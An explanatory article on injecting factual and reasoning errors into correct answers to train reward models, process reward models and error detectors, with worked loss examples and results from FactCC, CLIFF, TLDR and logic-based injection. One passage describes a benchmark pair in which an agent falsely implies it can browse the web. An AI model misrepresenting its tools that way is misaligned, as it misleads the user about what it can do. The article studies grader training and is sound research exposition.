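# Injected factual and reasoning errors as training negatives for reward models and verifiers

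## What are injected errors, and why train reward models on them?

An injected error is a mistake deliberately added to a correct text by a person, a rule or a language model. Developers use these errors to train models that grade other models' output. Training a grader requires bad answers as well as good ones, and changing one fact in a correct answer is an easy way to produce a bad one.

Much of a language model's behaviour comes from training on automatic grades. In mathematics and programming, developers can often check an answer against a known solution, but open-ended tasks offer no such check. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) explains that developers have turned to language models to judge answers to these tasks against a list of criteria, and that the training then depends strongly on the quality of the judge. Verifier is the general term for a trained model that judges whether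 an answer, or a step in one, is correct. A critic describes in words what is wrong with an answer, while a detector is a classifier that only marks whether a text or program contains an error. The policy is the language model whose answers are graded.

### How a reward model learns from pairs

A reward model takes a prompt and an answer and scores the answer with a single number, where higher means better. To build one, developers usually take a language model and add a small layer that converts its internal state at the end of the answer into a score. They then train the model on preference pairs, each consisting of a prompt x, a preferred answer y⁺ and a dispreferred answer y⁻, called the "negative".

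The training rests on the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons. It sets the probability that y⁺ beats y⁻ at σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)), where r is the score and the sigmoid function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Training makes the recorded preferences as probable as possible, which amounts to minimising, on average over all pairs, the loss

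L = −log σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)).

The formula uses only the difference between the two scores, so, as the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out, adding the same constant to every score would not change any preference probability.

If the preferred answer in a pair scores 1.2 and the other scores 0.4, the difference is 0.8, σ(0.8) is about 0.69, and the loss is −log 0.69, or 0.37. If the model had swapped the two scores, the loss would be 1.17. If it had scored the preferred answer 5 points higher than the other, the loss would be below 0.01.

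A pair's effect on the model's parameters follows the same pattern, because the gradient of the loss carries the factor 1 − σ(difference). *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) notes that the gradient is large when the two scores are close and vanishes as the model grows confident. The model therefore learns almost nothing from a pair it already separates easily. In the example, the factor is 0.31 for the original pair, 0.69 for the reversed pair and 0.007 for the pair whose scores are 5 points apart.

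A developer can use a trained reward model to pick the highest-scoring of N answers sampled from the policy (best-of-N), or use its scores as the reward in reinforcement learning.

### A label for every step

An ordinary reward model grades the answer as a whole. For long reasoning that is rather coarse, since a solution can reach the right result through faulty steps, and a wrong solution may be sound until its last line. A process reward model (PRM) scores each step instead. It needs no pairs: its training data are solutions with a label on each step, and its usual loss is the cross-entropy over the steps,

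L = −Σᵢ [cᵢ log pᵢ + (1 − cᵢ) log(1 − pᵢ)].

Here cᵢ is 1 for a correct step and 0 for a wrong one, and pᵢ is the PRM's estimate of the probability that step i is correct, given the problem and the steps before it. A wrong step adds 0.16 to the loss if the PRM gives it a probability of 0.15, and 2.30 if the PRM gives it 0.90.

The first error is the earliest step that does not follow from what comes before it. After that step, "correct" becomes ambiguous, because a later step may be calculated correctly from a wrong number. For this reason, *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) defines its labels by the position of the first error. In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, an influential OpenAI study, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) likewise gave their PRM no labels past the first wrong step.

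To compare whole solutions, the step scores for each solution have to be combined into one number. Lightman and colleagues multiplied them, whereas *Efficient PRM Training Data Synthesis via Formal Verification* (Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) used the lowest. A solution whose three steps score 0.98, 0.15 and 0.90 gets 0.13 by the first method and 0.15 by the second. With either method, one bad step is enough to give the solution a low score, provided the PRM scores that step low.

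### Why useful wrong answers are scarce

Bad answers are easy to find, but most are bad in ways that take no knowledge to notice. A reward model trained to prefer a good answer over an answer to a different question will learn to tell topics apart. Wrong reasoning steps borrowed from other problems are often too easy to spot because they are unrelated to the context, as Agrawal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models*. Lightman and colleagues likewise found human labels less valuable when used on solutions with obvious mistakes.

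If the better answers in the training data also tend to be longer or tidier, a reward model can lower its loss just as well by favouring length and tidiness as by favouring truth. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) tested reward models and language-model judges and found an 89.5% preference for structured answers and a 60.1% preference for verbose ones. A model that relies on style can pass an ordinary test and fail a stricter one. In *RightDiff* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026), the reward model SteerLM-RM-70B picked the better answer in 88.8% of cases on RewardBench, a general benchmark of preference pairs, but in only 52.5% on RM-Bench, which penalises sensitivity to style. Guessing would give 50%. *SteerRM* (2026) reports that many reward models score close to chance on RM-Bench's hard setting, which controls for style.

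The training therefore lacks hard negatives, which are wrong answers that look right on the surface. The model scores them close to the correct answer or above it, and because of how the loss is calculated, it learns more from them than from other negatives.

These are also the answers that do damage later. Agrawal and colleagues report that one public PRM, Qwen-PRM-7B, recognised 95.4% of the correct steps on the benchmark PRMBench but only 30.7% of the wrong ones. They blame the training data in part: in PRM800K, the set of step labels that Lightman and colleagues released, 73.1% of the steps are correct, although only 14.2% of the solutions are correct throughout. They also show why the failure matters for best-of-N. Suppose that a share p of the policy's answers is correct, and that a verifier with a simple yes-or-no output accepts all of these and a share α of the wrong ones. As N grows,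 the chance that the selected answer is correct approaches

p / (p + (1 − p)α).

If half of the sampled answers are correct (p = 0.5) and the verifier accepts 40% of the wrong ones (α = 0.4), the accepted answer is correct at most 71% of the time, however many answers are sampled. A verifier that accepts no wrong answers but rejects some correct ones only makes the search longer.

An obvious source of hard negatives is natural errors, the mistakes a model makes while trying to answer correctly. Fluent models make convincing ones, but someone must find them and mark where they are. For *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (2022), annotators received a problem, a reference solution and a model's solution, and marked the first step with a major mistake. About 20% of the data was discarded because of low agreement between annotators or ambiguous problems, which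 left 1,560 solutions. Lightman and colleagues collected 800,000 step labels on 75,000 solutions. To get more from each label, they mainly showed annotators "convincing wrong-answer solutions", which the current PRM rated highly although the final answer was wrong. In a smaller simulation, with a large PRM in place of the human annotators, they estimated that this selection made labelling about 2.6 times as data-efficient.

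More convincing errors are harder to label. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) warns that labels may become noisy and expensive when the two answers in a pair are too similar. Kamoi and colleagues note that ProcessBench, a benchmark with human labels for the first error, excludes 30% of its annotated solutions because the annotators disagreed.

Automatic labelling avoids the need for annotators, but its labels are noisy. The common method, Monte Carlo rollouts, has a model continue from a given step many times and scores the step by the share of continuations that reach the right final answer. This score can be wrong because a capable model may recover from a bad step and a weak one may fail after a good step. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026) found that such labels correlate poorly with human ones, regardless of the model's strength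 or the number of continuations.

Relying on natural errors raises two further difficulties. *StructReward* (2026) observes that a natural wrong solution may contain several interacting errors. Such a solution is a poor example of any one of them. A good model may also make almost no errors on easy problems. *Efficient Process Reward Modeling via Contrastive Mutual Information* (2026) draws its wrong answers from the model itself, but uses edits such as a changed operator or a flipped sign when the model keeps getting the problem right.

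### What injection offers

Injection reverses the order of work. Instead of collecting wrong answers and searching them for the error, the developer starts from a correct answer and decides where the error shall be. Consider the question of when Marie Curie won her second Nobel Prize, and this pair of answers:

- Preferred: "Marie Curie won her second Nobel Prize, in Chemistry, in 1911."
- Dispreferred: "Marie Curie won her second Nobel Prize, in Chemistry, in 1921."

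The two answers have the same length, tone and format, and differ only in the year. The developer knows which one is the original, so no one has to label the pair.

The same can be done with the solution to a math problem. Six friends together have 200 euros, and each buys a train ticket for 14 euros and a museum ticket for 9. How much is left?

| Step | Correct solution | Solution with an altered number | Label for the altered solution |
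|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Each pays 14 + 9 = 23 | Each pays 14 + 9 = 23 | correct |
| 2 | Together they pay 6 × 23 = 138 | Together they pay 6 × 23 = 128 | wrong (first error) |
| 3 | 200 − 138 = 62 is left | 200 − 128 = 72 is left | none |

Annotators don't have to read the altered solution to find the mistake in step 2. Step 3 carries the wrong number forward, as a person's working would, though an injector could also leave the original step 3 unchanged. The original and altered solutions form a preference pair, and the altered one can also be used to train a process reward model because the position of its wrong step is known.

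Chi and Wang (2026), in *Verifiable Counterfactual Supervision for Process Reward Models*, argue for injecting errors because the developer can choose the position and, within limits, the type of the mistake. They argue that rollouts, which infer the quality of a step from final outcomes, give little control over either. The two solutions in each of their pairs share every step before the error. In *StructReward*, a strong language model rewrites exactly one step of a correct solution, and a program then confirms that only that step has changed materially.

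Labeling injected errors usually takes little work, but an edit can leave a statement true, so careful developers check the result. *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?* (2026), a study of how well people spot mistakes in reasoning, used injected errors because natural ones were hard to control, and verified all 42 altered solutions by hand. Checking by hand is manageable at that scale, but a training set of many thousands needs an automatic check, or the developer has to tolerate some false labels.

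Developers also combine the sources. In *Aligning Agents via Planning*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) assembled a benchmark of runs by AI agents, which are language models that carry out tasks with tools. About 70% of the runs came straight from models, 22% from edits and 8% from rule-based injection. The altered runs widen the range of hard negatives.

An on-policy error is a natural error made by the policy that the developer wants to score or train. The distinction matters for training because different models may go wrong in different places. The solutions in PRM800K all came from one model, which Lightman and colleagues had fine-tuned from GPT-4, so their mistakes are on-policy only for that model. An injected error is never on-policy, even when the surrounding text is. *StructReward* starts from correct solutions by the current policy, but the wrong step comes from another model that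 was asked to write one.

### Errors or edits?

The loss does not specify why the second answer is worse. If an injector tends to pick years that look out of place in their sentences, the reward model can learn to penalize such years without learning the facts about Marie Curie. Any such regularity, left by editing and absent from natural errors, is an injection signature. Agrawal and colleagues avoid synthetic edits partly because a model may exploit superficial artifacts in them, and Kamoi and colleagues object that the method yields "artificial and unnatural errors". Both groups make these remarks while introducing a rival method, so the remarks are better treated as a hypothesis than a finding. They raise the question of whether a model trained on injected errors detects the errors themselves or signs of editing.

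A result from a neighbouring field shows the worry is reasonable. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (Xu and Gao, 2026) examines a benchmark for identifying the turn at which an AI agent's run went wrong, which includes both injected and natural failures. Xu and Gao trained a simple classifier on the words of one turn at a time, so it could not check a claim against anything earlier. It found the faulty turn in 65.7% of the runs with injected errors and 20.0% of those with natural ones. GPT-4.1, without special training, found it in 48.1% and 54.5%. The two groups also differ in subject matter, since every coding failure in the test is injected and most failures in agentic tasks are natural. Within the agentic tasks alone, the classifier's gap shrank from 45.7 points to 12.5. That comparison covers only 68 runs, and its margin of error includes zero.

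## How is a false statement put into a correct answer?

An injector can falsify a sentence by applying a fixed rule, by deleting a phrase and having a language model fill the gap, or by having a language model rewrite the sentence. In "Marie Curie shared the 1903 physics prize with Pierre Curie", a rule might change 1903 to 1911, a model filling the gap after "with" might write "Albert Einstein", and a model rewriting the sentence might change the physics prize to the chemistry prize. Much of the work on these methods concerns news summaries and image captions, where a correct text already exists and claims can be checked against the article or picture.

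### Swapping words by rule

FactCC is an early detector of factual errors in news summaries. Kryściński, McCann and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating the Factual Consistency of Abstractive Text Summarization*, first studied the output of the summarisers of their day. Most factual errors involved a wrong name, number or pronoun, so they wrote rules that produce such errors:

1. Pick a random sentence from a news article and label it correct.
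2. Translate it into another language and back to get a paraphrase, and label that correct too.
3. Apply each rule to the sentence and its paraphrases: replace a name or a number with another from the article, exchange a pronoun, or add or remove "not". Label every result incorrect.
4. Duplicate or delete a few random words in correct and incorrect examples alike, to imitate the glitches of machine-written text.

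This procedure made 1,003,355 examples from CNN and Daily Mail articles, 50.2% of them incorrect. Kryściński and colleagues used them to train BERT, a small language model, to decide whether a sentence agrees with an article. The resulting model, FactCC, reached 74.15% accuracy, with both classes weighted equally, on 503 sentences that real summarisers had written. BERT trained on existing datasets for textual entailment and fact-checking reached only 51.51% and 52.07%, barely better than guessing. Part of FactCC's advantage may come from training on news articles rather than from the injected errors, since the other two datasets cover different kinds of text. Most of FactCC's mistakes involved summaries that violated common sense, an error that people notice easily but that is hard to produce by rule.

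The name rule put people, places and institutions into one group, so it could turn "Charlton coach Guy Luzon" into "Charlton coach Bordeaux", which a detector can reject without reading the article. Later injectors have more safeguards. For *Diagnosing the Sources of Compositional Failure in Vision-Language Models* (2026), a program replaces one element of a caption, checks the result's grammar and then filters it. The program makes up to ten attempts to find four valid false captions for each true one and drops the true caption if it fails, so the final set over-represents captions that are easy to falsify.

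Rules are still used, partly because they need very little computation. In *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling*, Li, Fan and colleagues (2026) train a reward model for image descriptions largely on captions in which a rule has changed one word for a colour, number, size or position. For example, a red fence becomes a blue one. Their program built 22,000 pairs in ten seconds on one processor core. With equal numbers of pairs, the edited captions raised the reward model's accuracy by 3 to 5 points more than RLAIF-V, a curated preference dataset. In that comparison, they trained only one small layer on top of a fixed network. When they trained the whole network on the curated pairs, its accuracy rose by 11 points.

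### Masking a phrase and refilling it

A swap within an article can only reuse what the article contains, but summarisers also add unsupported details. In *CLIFF* (Cao and Wang, 2021), annotators marked the errors in 600 machine-written summaries. When the language model BART summarised articles from the news dataset XSum, 58.7% of its summaries contained at least one "extrinsic" error, meaning words that neither the article nor Wikipedia supported.

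To imitate these errors, Cao and Wang blank out a name in a correct summary and let BART fill the gap without seeing the article. They keep the result only if it contains a name found in neither the article nor the original summary. In one example, an owl "found emaciated in Flintshire" becomes one found "in a field in South Yorkshire". A second version blanks out two related phrases together, and the owl becomes one "found dead in London". Because BART doesn't see the article, the new text can drift off topic, which makes it easy to recognise. Cao and Wang therefore also tried regeneration, in which a summariser reads the article and the start of the correct summary, then writes the rest.

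Cao and Wang's last source of wrong summaries is the summariser's own unedited output. They kept the summaries in which it had given a low probability to the first token of a name or number. For example, BART gave a probability of 0.10 to the start of "Manchester City", which was an error, and 0.92 to "Wayne", which was correct though absent from the article. Low probability only suggests an error, so some of these "wrong" summaries may be correct. The errors in the others are on-policy, because Cao and Wang used them to train the same summariser that made them.

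CLIFF trains a summariser, not a grader, to separate its internal representations of correct and wrong summaries, so its results are only indirect evidence about reward models. The table gives scores on QuestEval, an automatic measure of factual consistency, for summarisers built on the models BART and PEGASUS.

| Source of wrong summaries | BART, XSum | BART, CNN/Daily Mail | PEGASUS, XSum | PEGASUS, CNN/Daily Mail |
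|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary training) | 33.09 | 50.94 | 32.50 | 50.21 |
| Summaries of other articles | 33.18 | 50.99 | 32.64 | 51.03 |
| FactCC's rules | 33.15 | 51.02 | 32.96 | 51.00 |
| Name swapped for one of the same type | 33.30 | 51.05 | 33.09 | 51.16 |
| Masked name refilled | 33.32 | 50.98 | 33.09 | 51.13 |
| Masked relation refilled | 33.35 | 51.03 | 33.06 | 51.17 |
| Regenerated from a name onwards | 33.15 | 51.04 | 33.09 | 50.99 |
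| Regenerated from a relation onwards | 33.22 | 50.96 | 33.16 | 51.16 |
| Low-confidence summaries, unedited | 33.35 | 51.05 | 33.21 | 50.85 |

The unedited summaries ranked first or tied for first in three columns but scored below every other source of wrong summaries in the fourth. The methods that edit a correct summary score within about 0.2 points of one another in each column, and simply swapping a name for another of the same type does about as well as the more elaborate edits. Mixing sources helped more in one case, BART on CNN/Daily Mail, where adding name swaps to the low-confidence summaries raised the score from 51.05 to 51.32.

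Human judges also compared some of the BART summarisers with an ordinarily trained one, on 100 articles from each dataset. On XSum, they rated summaries from the model trained on low-confidence summaries as more factual than the ordinary model's in 31.3% of cases and less factual in 7.0%. For the model trained on summaries of other articles, the figures were 21.7% and 10.3%. These two models did equally well on CNN/Daily Mail. The judges did not evaluate any summariser trained on edited summaries by CLIFF's method, so only the automatic score supports the ranking of the edits.

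### Asking a language model to write the error

A capable language model can change a sentence in ways no one has written a rule for. *A Paragraph is Worth a Thousand Captions* (2026) uses a typical prompt. Qwen2-VL is given a correct caption and told to write five false ones of similar style and length. Each must change at least one important visual detail, such as an object, a colour or an action, but still sound plausible and not mention that it is false.

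Fu, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *TLDR*, apply the method on a larger scale to train a reward model that scores every token of an image description. Their injector, Llama-3.1-70B, works from the text and never sees the image. It has a separate prompt for each of eight kinds of error:

- spatial relationship (left becomes right);
- visual attribute (yellow becomes blue);
- attribute binding (two objects exchange colours);
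- object identity (a dog becomes a cat);
- counting (one duck becomes four);
- small objects (a thin cloud disappears from the sky);
- text in the image (a shirt with "heavy fog" on it now reads "happy frog");
- counterfactuals (a soldier becomes a soldier with no sword in hand).

The prompts specify a minimal change with the same formatting. The one for question answering also includes an instruction for the injector to leave existing typos alone. If the injector corrected them, the false answers would have fewer typos than the true ones, and a reward model could learn to detect typos instead of false statements. Fu and colleagues then use a second prompt to check that the new caption differs from the old one in the intended way and is not just a paraphrase. They discard edits that fail. Some failures are unavoidable, because a text-reading error can't be added to the caption of an image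 that contains no text. A program then compares the two versions and labels the changed tokens wrong and the others correct.

On test captions with errors injected in the same way, the token-level model judged 83.1% of the descriptions correctly with a small base model and 88.2% with a larger one, compared with 81.1% and 86.7% for a conventional reward model trained on the same data with one label per description. The token-level model was worse at locating the wrong words, with an average precision of only 41.3% and 45.7%. Its token accuracy was near 99%, but that means little because more than 95% of the tokens are correct. Fu and colleagues also ran a small human check on captions that three other models had written unprompted, and found that the token-level model missed errors at a rate of 8.7% to 10.5% per sentence.

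Some models follow such prompts better than others. *PolyGen* (2026) compared five similarly sized language models as injectors. Each wrote 4,000 captions with one changed attribute, such as colour or position, and 800 harmless paraphrases as a control. The five models then voted on what had changed in each caption, if anything. Llama-3.1-8B was far better than the rest at changing only the requested attribute.

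Li and colleagues reject model-written negatives because model captions differ from human ones in length and style as well as in factual content. When they trained their reward model to prefer human captions to a model's captions of the same images, it scored 36% on a benchmark where guessing gives 50%. It also consistently picked the captions with more invented content. But in that test, the negatives were whole captions written by a model. A prompt that allows only a minimal edit keeps most of the human wording, so the result is weaker evidence against negatives made that way.

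### From sentences to agent transcripts

The same methods work on transcripts of AI agents, where the false statement may be a claim about what a tool returned. Plan-RewardBench, the mixed benchmark by Wang and colleagues, contains 1,171 pairs of transcripts in four families: refusing unsafe requests, coping without a suitable tool, complex planning, and recovering from errors. Altered transcripts make up 30% of the benchmark. If that figure counts both transcripts in every pair, and no preferred transcript was altered, then about 60% of the dispreferred transcripts were altered.

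The rules drop or swap a constraint such as a budget, corrupt an amount, replace one entity with a similar one, or make the agent repeat a failed tool call unchanged. For the minimal edits, a language model takes a run that judges scored highly and introduces one kind of failure at a time. It may change only the text that the agent shows the user and must keep every tool call and tool response. A grader can therefore find the error by comparing the agent's claims with the tool responses.

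In one published pair, both answers are wrong, and the preferred one is only slightly less so. A parent asks about storms before collecting the children from soccer practice, but the agent has only tools for finding wallpapers. In both answers, the agent wrongly offers to look up the weather with "other tools". In the dispreferred answer, it also asks which weather website the user prefers, which suggests that it can browse the web.

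The best grader, the language model Qwen-Plus, chose the preferred run 69.96% of the time, averaged over the parts of the benchmark. Wang and colleagues break the results down by family but not by the origin of the dispreferred run, so the results don't show whether graders spot edited failures more easily than natural ones.

### Edits that stay true

Changing 1903 to 1911 makes the sentence about the Curies false, but replacing Pierre Curie with Henri Becquerel leaves it true, because all three shared the prize. An injector that labels the new sentence false has produced a mislabelled negative. FactCC can make this mistake because it labels every swapped sentence incorrect without checking it, and it takes the new name from the same article, where a fellow laureate is quite likely to appear.

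If the edited sentence is still true, the damage depends on the kind of training. In a preference pair, the two sentences should get equal scores, but the loss keeps pushing the original's score higher. The reward model can reduce this loss only by using something other than truth, such as how often a name occurs near Marie Curie's. A detector or a step-scoring model is trained on the true sentence with the label "wrong". If it correctly gives the sentence a 95% chance of being true, its loss is −log 0.05, or about 3.0, compared with 0.05 under the right label. The wrong label therefore has a stronger effect on a detector that is more confident the sentence is true.

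Choosing carefully which detail to change prevents some of these cases. A given prize has one year but may have several winners, so changing the year is more likely to make the statement false. This still depends on the wording. "Marie Curie won a Nobel Prize in 1903" stays true if the year is changed to 1911, when she won her second.

Checks catch other faulty edits. The simplest ones test whether an edit changed the sentence's meaning, but the changed sentence can still be true. Swapping in Becquerel's name, for example, would pass CLIFF's filter whenever the article doesn't mention him. The label "wrong" is then defensible for a summariser, since a summary should stick to its article, but it is an error for a grader of facts because the sentence is still true. The swap would also pass a check like the one for captions in *TLDR*, because it changes who is named instead of paraphrasing the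 sentence.

For question answering, Fu and colleagues use a stricter check. They give a language model a descriptive paragraph, the question and the altered answer, and discard the answer if the model finds it valid. The model would catch the Becquerel swap if the paragraph listed all three laureates, but would miss it if the paragraph mentioned only the Curies. Similarly, if a picture shows a dog and a cat and the caption mentions only the dog, an injector that cannot see the picture may replace "dog" with "cat" and produce another true caption. A checker with a search tool or broad knowledge would miss fewer such cases, though it would still accept a true statement as an error if it could not confirm that the statement was true.

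Wang and colleagues also have a judge model compare the two runs in each pair, and they keep the pair only if the judge confirms the intended preference. Two people independently chose the better run in 291 pairs. Cohen's κ, which measures how far the two annotators agreed with each other beyond chance, was between 0.71 and 0.86 depending on the family. It does not measure how often they agreed with the benchmark's label. Filtering by a judge can also discard correctly labelled hard negatives, because a judge that overlooks a subtle error may fail to confirm the preference.

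## How is a wrong step put into a correct solution?

Later lines of a solution often depend on earlier ones, so an injector that changes one line must either leave the later lines alone or recompute them. Suppose a shop receives 12 boxes of 8 pens, and 15 pens are faulty. How many pens work? The correct solution has two lines, 12 × 8 = 96 and 96 − 15 = 81. If the injector changes the first result to 86, the error is unpropagated if it leaves the second line alone and propagated if it recomputes that line as 86 − 15 = 71.

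### One wrong line, different labels

| Version | Line 1 | Line 2 | Label for an outcome verifier | PRM label, line 1 | PRM label, line 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 12 × 8 = 96 | 96 − 15 = 81 | correct | correct | correct |
| Unpropagated error | 12 × 8 = 86 | 96 − 15 = 81 | correct | wrong | none or wrong |
| Propagated error | 12 × 8 = 86 | 86 − 15 = 71 | wrong | wrong | none or wrong |

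An outcome verifier judges the solution as a whole, and developers usually label its training data by checking the final answer. The unpropagated version still gives 81, the right number of pens, so it passes this check and can't serve as a negative. A PRM can learn from both altered versions because line 1 is wrong in each.

Line 2 comes after the first error, so Lightman and colleagues would leave it unlabelled. Chi and Wang label the first wrong step and every later step as wrong, reasoning that the later steps rest on an invalid beginning. If the error is at step 4 of 7, their PRM receives four "wrong" labels for one mistake. Such a PRM learns to judge whether anything has gone wrong so far, rather than whether the current step is sound. The difference matters little when the lowest step score decides the ranking, as in Chi and Wang's experiments, but it would matter to someone looking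 for the line to repair.

A grader also needs different skills to catch the two kinds of error. It can find the unpropagated error by noticing that 86 becomes 96 on the next line, but it has to calculate 12 × 8 to find the propagated one. *StructReward* rewrites one step and keeps all others unchanged, so it produces unpropagated errors whenever a later step uses the altered result.

Language models also reach right answers through wrong steps without anyone inserting an error. In *PROCESSBENCH*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024) had experts check solutions by twelve models. The experts found a wrong step in 3.5% of the solutions with correct final answers on GSM8K, a set of grade-school problems, and in 51.8% of those on the olympiad-level problems of Omni-MATH. An outcome label would mark all of these solutions as correct. However, few of them may resemble the pen solution, where the error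 isn't carried into later steps, because the experts also counted missing justifications as errors.

### Building the error in formal logic

Recomputing a subtraction is easy. Recomputing an argument in prose is not, because no simple program can determine what would follow from a false sentence. Chi and Wang therefore construct their solutions in formal logic and turn them into prose only at the end:

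1. **Build a correct chain.** Starting from a target conclusion, a program works backwards through a pool of rule templates. A symbolic prover, which checks whether a conclusion follows from given facts and rules, confirms each step.
2. **Pick a step k** for the error.
3. **Alter the step in a way that fits its rule.** A rule of the form "exactly one of A and B is true" invites the misreading "at least one is true", for instance, while "if A then B" invites use in the wrong direction.
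4. **Check the altered step.** If the prover can still derive the new conclusion from the starting facts and the steps before k, the program discards the example.
5. **Recompute the rest.** The wrong conclusion joins the known facts, and the prover works out all later steps from there.
6. **Translate both chains into prose.** A language model writes a short background story and a sentence for each fact, and both chains use the same ones. For the text that the PRM will read, the prompt forbids words that would give the label away, such as "mistake", "invalid" and "unsupported".

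The check in step 4 counts a conclusion as wrong if nothing earlier in the solution supports it, even if the conclusion happens to be true. This fits the definition of a first error, and it is stricter than checking whether an edit changed the meaning of a sentence.

The training set has 20,000 examples covering eleven types of error. Chi and Wang adjusted the proportions so that the types their templates produce most easily would not dominate the set.

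| Type of error | What the altered step does | Share |
|---|---|---|
| "Exactly one" read as "both or neither" | Gives A and B the same truth value | 18.1% |
| "Exactly one" read as "at least one" | Lets A and B both be true | 18.0% |
| "And" confused with "or" | Treats "A or B" as if both had to hold, for example | 18.0% |
| Dropped condition | Ignores part of a compound condition | 9.7% |
| Misused implication | Given "if A then B" and B false, concludes that A is true | 7.3% |
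| Converse | Given "if A then B" and B true, concludes that A is true | 6.5% |
| Redundant step | Repeats an earlier derivation | 5.9% |
| Circular reference | Makes two steps support each other | 4.7% |
| Partial evaluation | Settles one part of a compound statement from another part alone | 4.6% |
| Missing prerequisite | Uses a fact that no step has yet established | 4.3% |
| Change under a false condition | Given "if A then B" and A false, overwrites the known value of B | 2.9% |

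The conclusion may be true despite a converse error, redundant step, circular reference or missing prerequisite. In these cases, the program checks directly for the structural fault, such as a rule used backwards or a fact used too early.

In one published example, about a baker called Monkey Buns, the correct chain establishes that he makes animal-shaped pastries and uses this to conclude that baking brings him joy. The altered chain omits the step about the pastries but still concludes that baking brings him joy. Its remaining steps match the correct chain and lead to the same correct conclusion, that he never took over the family bakery. Recomputing the later steps therefore doesn't guarantee a wrong final answer, and an outcome verifier would have to accept this chain.

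It is doubtful that redundant steps should count as injected errors. A step that repeats an earlier derivation follows from what comes before it, so it isn't a first error by the usual definition. The training data still marks it and every later step as wrong. A PRM trained on such examples may learn to score solutions lower for restating a result, which is usually harmless.

To test how hard the injected errors are to find, Chi and Wang gave 100 chains of 7 to 10 steps to general language models. Gemini-3.1 classified 94.1% of the steps correctly and located the first error in 82.5% of the chains. The figures were 86.6% and 57.5% for GPT-5, and 47.9% and 16.0% for GPT-4o. Chi and Wang conclude that locating the first error takes more than ordinary step classification. But much of the gap arises because a model must judge every step correctly up to and including the first error. If it judged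 each step independently with 94.1% accuracy, it would locate a first error at step 4 in 78% of cases.

### What a PRM gained from the logic errors

Chi and Wang trained PRMs from two general models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B, and used them for best-of-8 selection on seven reasoning benchmarks. The untrained version of the same model wrote the eight candidates, so any improvement comes from choosing better among them. The table gives the average accuracy.

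| How the answer was selected | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen-2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model as scorer | 0.528 | 0.567 |
| Best rival scorer trained on other data | 0.575 | 0.610 |
| PRM trained on the injected logic errors | 0.591 | 0.615 |
| Most frequent answer among the eight | 0.574 | 0.540 |
| Perfect selection | 0.860 | 0.800 |

The PRM clearly beats the untrained scorer with both models, but with Qwen it leads the best competing method by only 0.005. The Llama PRM's average rose from 0.545 after 5,000 examples to 0.591 after 20,000.

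It is unclear whether the Llama PRM beats a simple vote. Chi and Wang report an average of 0.574 for taking the most frequent answer, but the seven benchmark scores they list for it average 0.609, which is higher than their PRM's average. At least one of the listed scores must be wrong, because they report that voting picks a correct answer in 72.0% of cases on the temporal reasoning benchmark, but that the eight candidates include a correct one in only 60.4%. The Qwen figures are consistent and show the PRM well ahead of voting.

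Chi and Wang then tested the Llama PRM, which had been trained only on logic, on the human-labelled mathematics solutions in ProcessBench. The F1 score here is the harmonic mean of how often the model locates the first error in faulty solutions and how often it accepts correct ones, so a model that accepts every solution scores 0. The next table compares the results with those Zheng and colleagues report for PRMs trained on natural mathematics solutions.

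| Model | GSM8K | MATH | OlympiadBench | Omni-MATH | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, untrained | 3.8 | 3.0 | 5.3 | 4.1 | 4.1 |
| The same, 5,000 logic examples | 18.0 | 10.3 | 4.1 | 7.9 | 10.0 |
| The same, 20,000 logic examples | 21.2 | 21.3 | 18.6 | 16.0 | 19.2 |
| RLHFlow-PRM-Mistral-8B, natural solutions | 50.4 | 33.4 | 13.8 | 15.8 | 28.4 |
| RLHFlow-PRM-Deepseek-8B, natural solutions | 38.8 | 33.8 | 16.9 | 16.9 | 26.6 |
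| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-PRM800K, natural solutions with human labels | 68.2 | 62.6 | 50.7 | 44.3 | 56.5 |

The two RLHFlow models are the closest comparison because they are also built on Llama-3.1. They were trained on natural solutions with automatic labels, broadly by the rollout method, and average 7 to 9 points more than the PRM trained on logic. They do better only on the easier problems of GSM8K and MATH. On the two olympiad-level sets, the logic-trained PRM does about as well or slightly better, though all three models score poorly. The gap on easy problems could be due to the difference in training subject just as well as to the difference between injected and natural errors. The Qwen model scores far higher than all three, but it also had human labels and a base model specialised in mathematics.

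Chi and Wang call the transfer preliminary. They acknowledge that a fixed set of templates may miss errors that language models make in open-ended reasoning, and that the method best suits arguments with an explicit logical form. They also want tests on more tasks and model families.

### Having a language model write the wrong step

A language model can write wrong steps without templates and directly in ordinary mathematical prose. Li, Luo and Du (2024), in *FG-PRM*, asked one for six types of error, which the pen problem can illustrate:

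- context inconsistency, which contradicts the problem ("there are 10 boxes");
- logical inconsistency, which misquotes an earlier step ("since there are 86 pens", after a line that found 96);
- instruction inconsistency, which departs from the task (counting the boxes instead of the working pens);
- calculation error (12 × 8 = 86);
- factual inconsistency, which contradicts general knowledge ("a dozen is ten");
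- fabrication, which cites something that cannot be verified, such as an invented theorem.

Llama-3-70B injects the errors in two stages. It first checks whether a correct step can be altered to contain the chosen type of error. A line of pure arithmetic, for example, contains no outside fact to falsify. It then receives the problem and the correct steps so far, and writes a wrong next step. The prompt describes the type of error and includes two examples with explanations. In the published cases the model writes only this one step, so it does not have to choose whether later steps build on the error.

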